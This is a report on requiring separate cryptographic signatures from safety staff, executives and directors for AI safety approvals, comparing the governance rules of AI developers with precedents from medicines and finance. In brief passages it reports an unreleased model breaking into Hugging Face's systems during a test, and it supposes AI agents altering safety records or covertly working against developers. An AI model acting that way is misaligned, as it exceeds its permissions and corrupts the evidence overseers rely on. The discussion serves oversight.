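# Separating signing authority among safety staff, executives and boards inside AI developers

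## Safety records, signatures and the executive who could change them

Separating signing authority means that a decision takes effect only once several people have signed it, each with a cryptographic key that nobody else in the organisation can use. In a company that develops advanced AI, the head of safety, the chief executive and members of the board might all have to sign before a new model is released. This is meant to protect the documents behind the decision, because the executives under most pressure to release a model may also have the power to alter those documents.

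A developer's safety records include its test results, risk reports, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), decisions and any written dissent. A safety approval is the recorded decision that staff may train a model further, use it inside the company or release it.

### How much can turn on one line

The *Risk Report* for August 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more than 80 pages long. The report's case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

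Developers set capability thresholds in advance and attach duties to them, so a short finding in a safety record, "above" or "below", determines what they must do next. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, this commitment also covers development.

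In 2026, changes to the wording of a safety assessment changed what OpenAI's staff could do with its model Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cyberattack, a conclusion its staff had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its tightened security controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* replaced "cannot rule out" with "meets", and stronger safeguards became a requirement.

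Some such lines record a judgment rather than a measurement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold at the point where AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. If a Risk Report covers a model past that point, and Anthropic has cut significant information from the public version, an outside reviewer must examine the report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares two of the company's stock-market filings. In the first, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next, filed on 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

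Such judgements leave a chief executive room to argue, in good faith or not, for a more convenient answer, and signatures do not change that. A recorded test result leaves less room, because anyone who wants a different answer has to run another test, persuade colleagues that the first was faulty, or change the record.

### Why the chief executive is the hard case

Ordinary controls on records depend on somebody with authority over the person being controlled. A manager reviews an employee's work, an administrator limits who can edit a file, and an employee who falsifies a result risks dismissal. Only the board has authority over the chief executive, and it meets occasionally and learns most of what it knows from management. The chief executive can usually hire and dismiss the head of safety, decide which team runs a test, and give orders to the administrators who control access to the database.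 Auditors use the term "management override" for senior managers setting aside the controls they are responsible for.

Two disputes at OpenAI give an idea of that power, though neither shows anyone tampering with a record. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Then, around the start of October, the company dismissed three employees from its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called the reasons pretexts. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside investigators of an attack by OpenAI's agents, wrote that the company gave him its reasons orally and put nothing in writing. OpenAI says all three broke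 clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a note that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, which reproduces the note.

Whichever account is right, a company's leadership can at short notice remove people who know what an investigation found. That matters a great deal if the only good evidence of a test result is the memory of the person who ran it.

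Anthropic recommends that companies whose AI can automate research use controls or monitoring to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the internal rules on using models. The recommendation concerns misuse of models, so extending it to the editing of records is an analogy, but in both cases the person to be restrained is in charge of the people doing the restraining. The policy also covers AI systems that might manipulate the evidence used to assess their own safety. A software agent running with an executive's permissions could quietly change any record that the executive could.

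### Hashes, keys and logs

The cryptography starts with a hash function, a fixed, public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 version. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find two files that share a hash, so two people can check that they hold identical documents by comparing hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes a method for models in which the producer hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes. The recipient recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if all of them match.

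A digital signature ties a hash to a key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US standards institute, gives each signer a pair of keys. The private key, also called the signing key, is a secret number. The public key corresponds to it, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it, so the signer can hand it to anyone. To sign a record r with private key s, software computes the hash H(r) and combines it with s to give a signature:

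σ = Sign(s, H(r))

Anyone with the record r, the signature σ and the public key p can then run Verify(p, H(r), σ), which returns yes or no. If someone has changed even a comma in r since it was signed, H(r) is different and the check returns no. Without the private key s, nobody can feasibly produce a σ that passes.

NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances from a valid signature: that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The standard's abstract adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, because the signatory "cannot easily repudiate" it later (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023). The mathematics alone shows only that a particular key signed these exact bytes. Linking the key to a person requires evidence that only that person controlled it.

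A signature can show that a record's bytes are unchanged, but showing that the record is true takes a different kind of evidence. In CoSAI's scheme, one kind of signed claim has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where the property can be a test score. If A signs a false score, the signature still verifies. A reader who discovers this knows whom to hold responsible and has a reason to trust A less next time.

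Signing records individually does not show whether one is missing, so engineers chain hashes into an append-only log. For records r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the first link is h₁ = H(r₁), the next is h₂ = H(h₁, r₂), and the next is h₃ = H(h₂, r₃). Each link depends on everything before it, so changing or removing r₁ alters every later link. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log of this family, with the hashes in a tree to keep checks quick, to make any later deletion or modification detectable. Detection works only if somebody has kept an earlier link to compare. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) adds that a log protects only the events in it, so the surrounding system has to ensure that every relevant event is recorded.

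A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs data on request without letting anyone copy the key. A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an independent service that a given hash existed at a given time. Revocation is a public announcement that a key should not be trusted from a stated time onward.

*NovaFabric* (2026) presents a system for sealing records of what AI agents did, and describes its signing methods as established prior art. Who should hold the keys at an AI developer remains an open question.

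### The test of 3 March

At a fictional developer, the safety team tests a new model on twenty dangerous tasks on 3 March. The company's published threshold is ten, and the model completes fourteen. The team records "14 of 20, above threshold", which under company policy blocks release until stronger safeguards are in place. Adding them would take months. The chief executive wants to release on 10 March and would like the record to read "below threshold".

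Five people may hold signing keys for safety approvals: the head of safety, the chief executive and three independent directors, who are board members not employed by the company. The rule under test requires signatures from the head of safety, the chief executive and at least one of the directors. Any set of keyholders that satisfies this rule is a quorum.

Suppose first that the company has no such rule and keeps its approvals as rows in a database. The row for 3 March records the model, the score, the finding and the approver's name. The chief executive asks an administrator to correct an error. The administrator changes the score from 14 to 8 and the finding from "above" to "below", and enters the head of safety as approver if that name is missing. Someone who reads the row on 10 March sees no sign of the change. The original may survive in a backup or an edit history, but administrators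 who answer to the same chief executive run those too.

Sharing copies of safety records is the older protection against executives altering them. Anthropic undertakes to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and an executive would then struggle to rewrite the report unnoticed. But copies protect only records that people have already circulated, and only four or five people may have read a score in a database.

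Now suppose the company buys a signing system in which a server signs every safety record with the company's single private key. Editing a signed record directly no longer works, because anyone with the public key can see that the old signature does not match the new text. So the chief executive has an engineer submit the altered record to the server, which signs it, and then has the old version deleted. The new signature is valid, so an auditor who checks it can confirm that the company's key signed the words "8 of 20, below threshold", but cannot tell from it that the record was altered.

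Stronger equipment gives only limited protection against a chief executive who wants to change a record. A hardware security module prevents anyone from stealing the signing key, but the chief executive only needs to have the module sign one more record. If the records form a hash chain, the company can recompute the chain from the altered entry onwards and sign the new last link within a second or so. Evidence that the company cannot take back gives better protection. A director who had noted the last link on 5 March would catch the mismatch, and an outside timestamp from 3 March would also help if someone beyond the chief executive's reach had kept it with the original record.

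CoSAI argues that signatures make tampering harder because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must compromise several parties, such as the system that generates a claim and the separate system that signs it. That holds for outsiders and junior employees, but the chief executive is in charge of both systems. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares the records that operators keep about their AI agents with aviation records. A crew may keep an honest and even tamper-evident logbook, but trusting it still requires trusting the crew. People can trust a flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

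Signing a record with the company key exposes any changes made after the record leaves the company. If two contradictory signed versions surface, the signatures also make it hard for the company to disown either one. But the key does not constrain the chief executive, who decides what the company signs with it.

With five separate keys, the chief executive can sign a release approval that rests on "below threshold" and look for a director willing to do the same. But no administrator can add the head of safety's signature, provided that the private key has never been on equipment the company controls. That condition is hard to meet. If the IT department issues the head of safety's signing device, keeps a spare copy of the key or can reset the login, the company effectively holds the key.

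No AI developer appears to sign its safety approvals in this way, so much of the evidence on whether it would work comes by analogy from finance, medicines, internet infrastructure and the custody of cryptocurrency. The questions are these:

- Who approves safety decisions at AI developers now, and could a director refuse?
- What does a person who signs an approval vouch for: the score, the test behind it, or only the decision?
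- Which combinations of keyholders should be enough, and who may change the list?
- Could the chief executive get the same release without a forged signature, by leaving the 3 March test out, ordering a new one or shipping the model with no approval at all?
- What if the head of safety signs under pressure, or a director signs whatever arrives?
- What happens when a key is lost, or when a signer is unreachable in an emergency?
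- If a signed record later turns out to be false, can the signer escape it by claiming that someone stole the key?

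## Who approves safety decisions at AI developers today

In the example of 3 March, the chief executive cannot release the model unless a director also signs. Directors at the largest AI developers seldom have that power. Under most of the rules these companies have published, executives decide and directors learn of the decision later. Requiring a director's signature would therefore change who decides, as well as how the company records the decision.

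In an approval, an adviser makes a recommendation that the decision-maker may reject, while someone with a veto can stop a decision before it takes effect. Others are only told about the decision afterwards. Some boards can also reverse a decision, but that is weaker than a veto if the public has already been using the model for a week.

### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, in force since 8 July 2026. Its subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then collects criticism from staff, and usually from outsiders it trusts. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans to develop or deploy models can go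 ahead.

Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, they promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Including the feedback is a protection because a director can read an employee's objection next to the conclusion it disputes. But the same two officials send the package, and a director cannot easily tell if a comment is missing.

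The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. It is most naturally read as requiring both to approve, so either can block. If the head of safety in the 3 March example were the RSO and refused to approve a report reading "below threshold", the chief executive would have no approved report. But the RSO is an employee, and separate signing authority is meant to address the chief executive's power over employees.

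Anthropic's board and the Trust have a veto in one situation. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks.

The weak point is that the policy does not specify who judges when the argument plays a "major role", but it makes the RSO responsible for judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. So one of the two people whose decision would need outside approval probably decides whether that approval is needed. The directors could object when they read the report, but by then the company may have acted on the decision.

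The duties of Anthropic's RSO include approving relevant decisions on developing or deploying models. The company does not write a new Risk Report for each model, so a release can fall between two reports. When it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The next Risk Report discusses whether such internal decisions still appear reasonable.

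A release on 10 March could easily fall into one of these gaps. The directors might then learn of the score of 14 out of 20 weeks or months after customers had the model, and only if the people writing the next report included it. The Trust receives regular briefings on training, test results and risk analyses, so it could learn of the score sooner, but the policy gives it no power to stop the release.

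Directors do not choose the tests either. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. It thought this was more practical than having the board approve them beforehand, because its most accurate tests changed so often. That reason is fair, since an outdated test can miss a new danger. But the change also means that a chief executive who dislikes a result does not need the board's permission to use a different test.

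### Outside reviewers and internal complaints

The Trust has more power over outside reviewers. Under an April 2026 amendment to the policy, it can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the individuals involved may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

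Anthropic must commission a review when a report on a model is heavily redacted and the company has concluded that the model is past the threshold for automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each determine that the redactions are serious enough to require the review.

That conclusion became harder to interpret in November 2026. Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing on 10 November. Zinner notes that a day earlier, the system card (a published safety summary) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said Anthropic did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But the duty to commission a review attaches to models,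 so it is arguable whether the duty now applies. The Trust can avoid the argument by requesting a review anyway.

Even a prompt review comes after the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic would like them to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require it. The reviewers' findings do not bind the company.

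On 5 November, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published an analysis of Anthropic's work that showed more clearly what a well-informed outsider can do. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. They read the public and private versions of the August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

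Checking signatures would not have revealed this problem. A public report can carry valid signatures from everyone who approved it and still give a weaker impression than the private one. METR found the difference because it had access to both versions. It accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and computing credits. Its findings came at least two months after the report they concerned.

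Staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, even though other executives ordinarily report to that person. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports of breaches, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

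About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. If each approver signed separately, the reviewer could confirm that the RSO approved a release on a given day by checking the RSO's signature and an outside timestamp, instead of relying on a database that the company runs.

### Rules that Anthropic recommends and rules it accepts

Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry control insiders up to and including the chief executive, but writes that it cannot commit to following this advice unilaterally. Its own plan at the same threshold is to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for, among other things, concerning behaviour by employees.

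Such logs might catch an administrator who changes 14 to 8. They would do less to restrain the chief executive if the people who maintain them and investigate the alerts worked for the chief executive. The plan does not give the logs to anyone outside the company.

When Anthropic changes the policy itself, the chief executive and the RSO propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The July version guarantees a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 people, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. That is plausible, but the change also leaves fewer people who would notice if someone altered the unredacted text.

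### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different functions recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

Suppose that the fictional company of 3 March used these rules. The advisory group could recommend against release until the safeguards were ready, and the chief executive could reject that recommendation without altering the test result or forging anything. A separate signing key for the group would preserve proof of its advice, so leadership could not later tell the board that the group had agreed, but it would not stop the release. The directors would need to see that proof in time to decide whether to reverse the decision.

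OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The most concrete change she reports is that OpenAI now requires monitoring of every token (the small pieces of text a model processes) during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs.

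The reason for the change was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A rule requiring the head of safety, the chief executive and a director to sign before a public release would not have covered the decision to test the model without monitoring unless it also required signatures for internal tests.

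The rewrite does not appear to have changed who decides. On 1 September, OpenAI was still classifying its Astra model under the Preparedness Framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

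On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews that a model must pass before advancing to each new stage. The reviewers' determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee has oversight. This wording doesn't specify who decides whether the group sees a particular case. If an executive can keep a case from reaching the group, then giving the group signing authority protects only the cases that reach it.

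OpenAI also has a second document, for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal framework also depends on training compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework need not. A signer would therefore need to know which definition of "catastrophic" applied. A model might be recorded as below a threshold under one document and treated differently under the other, without anyone having falsified either.

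Outside assessors are also gaining access to OpenAI's evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the firms may see unfinished models, source code, test data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps, and Apollo will check whether existing safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers.

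These assessors give advice and can publish it. They also serve as witnesses whom OpenAI does not employ. If Transluce had seen a test result of 14 out of 20, changing it to 8 in the company's database would no longer be enough to hide it. But the agreements do not give the four organisations a vote on releases.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have described their procedures in less detail. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. A model that reached one could go on general release only after the appropriate corporate governance body judged its safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. These councils are internal, so their members generally work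 for the company whose releases they judge.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams, with other specialists where needed, reviewed the risk that remained after safeguards. A leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework described plans to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattack and loss of control. A risk owner would be responsible for reducing the risk, which is a different job from approving a release.

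In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers estimated that a company adopting the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 52%.

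These scores measure how well the companies' published commitments meet the criteria, so a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly, and one whose executives ignored its excellent published rules could score well. Still, an employee or director who wants to refuse an approval is in a stronger position when the company has published a rule giving them that right.

### What outside rules require

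On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described that month in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty under it. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its agreements with the four assessors partly as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, so the accord has already influenced who sees safety evidence.

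The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no one person can carry out all of its steps. Its safety chapter, published in 2025, asks companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

- oversight, for example by a board committee
- ownership, by senior managers who run the activities that produce the risk
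- support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer
- assurance, by an internal auditor or someone in a similar position

Under the code, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run the research or product work that creates the risk. The code does not give that executive a veto, and they may still report to the chief executive. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined. The AI Act, on which the code is based, is binding. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information in answer to a request.

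California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their own framework. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

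The fine alone is a modest deterrent for a company that expects to earn far more from an early release. The company also pays the fine, while the chief executive makes the decision. The law's reporting duty may help more with altered records. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An executive cannot edit a summary the office already holds, but could arrange for something to be left out before it is sent.

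California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. A case like this could depend on who knew about a risk and when they approved the next step, and separately signed and timestamped records would help to establish both.

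New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state can seek them for false statements and missing reports.

### The roles side by side

None of these companies appears to have announced that it uses cryptographic signatures for safety approvals. Anthropic's policy describes its approvals in detail but does not mention such signatures or specify how the chief executive and the RSO should record their agreement. However, Anthropic has planned for more than one person to approve access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

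The table compares the published roles with the rule from the 3 March example. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks. "Not specified" means the framework does not clearly give that person or body one of these roles.

| Company or rule | Safety function | Chief executive or leadership | Board | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, usual case | Experts: advice. RSO: decision, jointly with the chief executive | Decision, jointly with the RSO | Notice | Trust: notice of the report, veto over the choice of outside reviewers. Reviewers: advice |
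| Anthropic, when the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | As in the usual case | As in the usual case | Veto | Trust: veto. Reviewers: advice |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group: advice | Decision | Oversight, with power to reverse | Outside assessors: advice |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils: decision | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Reviewers: advice | Decision | Not specified | Not specified |
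| xAI | Risk owners: responsible for reducing risks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Rule in the 3 March example | Head of safety: veto | Veto | Veto, if all three independent directors refuse | None |

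## What an approval signature commits the signer to

Anthropic's chief executive makes decisions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice and most directors are notified afterwards, but their digital signatures would all look alike. If the head of safety, the chief executive and a director all sign the record of 3 March, a reader can't tell from the signatures alone what each of them meant by signing.

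Someone who signs a safety record may mean any of five things:

- Authorship: I wrote this, or I ran this test and these are the results.
- Review: I checked somebody else's work.
- Approval: I consent to what the company is about to do.
- Receipt: I had this document by this date.
- Dissent: I disagree, for the reasons given here.

Confusing receipt, review and approval causes harm. If a company counts receipts as approvals, it will treat a director who only opened a file as having consented to a release. If readers mistake approval for review, they will believe the chief executive checked a test he never looked at.

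### The drug regulator's rule

As drug companies moved from paper to computers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on electronic signatures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), known as Part 11, requires each signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. These examples don't include receipt or dissent, but the list is open-ended.

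In a cryptographic system, the meaning has to be inside the signed data. For a record r, a stated meaning m and a time t, the signer would compute:

σ = Sign(s, H(r, m, t))

If the software signs only r and keeps the meaning in a separate database column, an administrator can change "received" to "approved" and the signature will still verify. Part 11 addresses this by requiring companies to protect the stated meaning with the same controls as the record. It also forbids changes that hide a record's earlier contents.

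Under Part 11, a username and password can count as a signature, and cryptography is not required. Companies must ensure that nobody can use another person's signature without at least one accomplice. That would stop a forger acting alone, but a chief executive with authority over an administrator could order the administrator to help.

### What each person can truthfully sign

The person who ran the test of 3 March is not one of the five keyholders, but needs a key to sign as the test's author. For each person, the table gives one statement they could honestly sign and one that goes beyond what they know.

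| Signer | Could truthfully sign | Could not truthfully sign without further work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester | "I ran these twenty tasks on this version of the model, and it completed fourteen" | "No other test gave a different result" |
| Head of safety | "I reviewed the method and the logs, and the result is above the threshold" | "The model has no dangers outside these tasks" |
| Chief executive | "I received this result, and I know of no other that would change the finding" | "I checked the test" |
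| Director | "I received the finding and the objections to it, and I consent to release" or "I refuse" | "The score is correct" |

The chief executive's statement about other results is the most useful one in the table. The head of safety may not know that another team ran a second test, but a chief executive who ordered it would. If the approval includes this statement, a chief executive who hid a bad result would have to sign a specific false statement instead of a general consent.

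### Should directors approve or only acknowledge?

Directors have good reasons to prefer signing to acknowledge receipt rather than to approve. They cannot rerun a test, and once they have approved a release, they find it harder to investigate management when something goes wrong, because the investigation will cover their own decision.

A signature that only acknowledges receipt still has some legal force. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The complaint gave enough reason to infer that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A director who signed for "14 of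 20, above threshold" on 4 March would find it hard to claim later that they had not been told about the result.

A receipt gives a director no way to refuse approval, because people should acknowledge a document they have received whatever they think of it. If a director's receipt completed the quorum, only the head of safety could block the chief executive, who can usually dismiss the head of safety.

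So the company should ask for both, as separate signatures. All three independent directors would sign to confirm they had received the test record soon after the test, and at least one would have to sign an approval before release. The chief executive could still take the approval to the director most likely to agree, but the other two would have the same record and could object. The approving director would vouch for the decision, and those who measured the score would vouch for the score. Delaware law already protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, so they need not claim to have checked the results themselves.

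### Signed dissent

A reader cannot tell from a missing signature alone whether the head of safety refused to sign, was on holiday, or was never asked. A signed dissent makes the refusal clear, and an administrator cannot delete a copy held outside the company.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how a signed approval can leave decision-makers unaware of opposition. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. Joe Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed it instead and faxed it, giving NASA the signature it wanted. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died. The presidential commission that investigated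 found that the people who made the final decision did not know the engineers still opposed the launch. McDonald's refusal had not reached them either.

A company could prevent this by making each approval cover the objections as well as the result. The approver would sign H(r, d), where r is the result and d is the file of dissents, and the release system would reject any approval that omitted d. An approver could still ignore the objections, but could not plausibly deny having received them.

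Company lawyers may discourage signed dissent because a plaintiff could use it in court. Cautious staff might also sign an objection to every release to protect themselves, and directors would soon stop reading them. A company could reduce these routine objections by asking dissenters to name the claim they dispute and what evidence would change their minds.

### The Qualified Person in medicines

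Under European law, a manufacturer cannot put any batch of medicine on sale until a named professional, its Qualified Person, has certified it. Directive 2001/83/EC normally requires this person to have a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science and at least two years' practical experience with an authorised manufacturer.

Under Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), whose current version took effect in April 2016, a Qualified Person who certifies a batch of medicine confirms that it was made and tested in line with GMP and the product's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person records the certification in a register open to inspectors. Certification is narrower than a finding that the medicine is safe, and the company that holds the marketing authorisation remains responsible for the product's safety and effectiveness over its lifetime. The Qualified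 Person may delegate most of the checking and rely on audits and written confirmations from counterparts at other sites.

The directive leaves penalties to national governments. They can use administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and can suspend a Qualified Person once proceedings begin. Whether criminal penalties also apply depends on national law.

In return, the signer gets some protection. The manufacturer must provide the facilities the Qualified Person needs, and must inform the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. The manufacturer is not prohibited from dismissing the person, but the regulator, which has power over its licence, hears about it. A head of safety at an AI developer has no clear equivalent protection. A rule requiring the company to tell an outside authority when it removes a keyholder would be easy to copy from medicines regulation.

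The directive does not always separate the signer from the licence holder, which weakens it as a precedent. It allows the holder of a manufacturing licence to act as the Qualified Person if suitably qualified.

Nobody appears to have measured how much personal certification improves medicines. European law requires it for every batch, so there are no uncertified batches to compare. The contamination of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, shows one limit of certification. In 2018, regulators found NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in a Chinese supplier's ingredient and traced it to a 2012 change in the manufacturing process. Qualified Persons had certified batches containing the ingredient for years because the standard tests did not look for NDMA. Similarly, the head of safety could honestly certify the result of 3 March while the model had a dangerous ability that none of the twenty tasks tested.

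### Chief executives who certify accounts

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is the closest precedent for making a chief executive sign personally. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company to each certify every annual and quarterly report. They confirm that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud involving managers.

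Section 906 requires a second certification, which carries criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

The word "knowing" protects an honest signer whose staff have lied. Many executives also protect themselves by having subordinates certify the figures they supply, which creates a record of who vouched for what. Section 806 protects employees from retaliation for reporting fraud.

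The evidence on whether certification works is mixed. In June 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered top executives at more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their financial reports, so researchers could study certification apart from the act's other reforms. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, found no detectable stock market response. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that shares in bank holding companies rose when their CEOs certified. Investors may have learned more from a signature at a bank because outsiders find its assets harder to value. Both studies measured investors' reactions, which are only indirect evidence of whether executives became more honest.

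*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study cannot separate the effect of certification from the effects of the act's other provisions or the shock of the scandals. The pattern should still worry anyone designing safety approvals, because if changing a test result from 14 to 8 became dangerous, a chief executive might instead order an easier test and truthfully certify the 8.

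### HealthSouth

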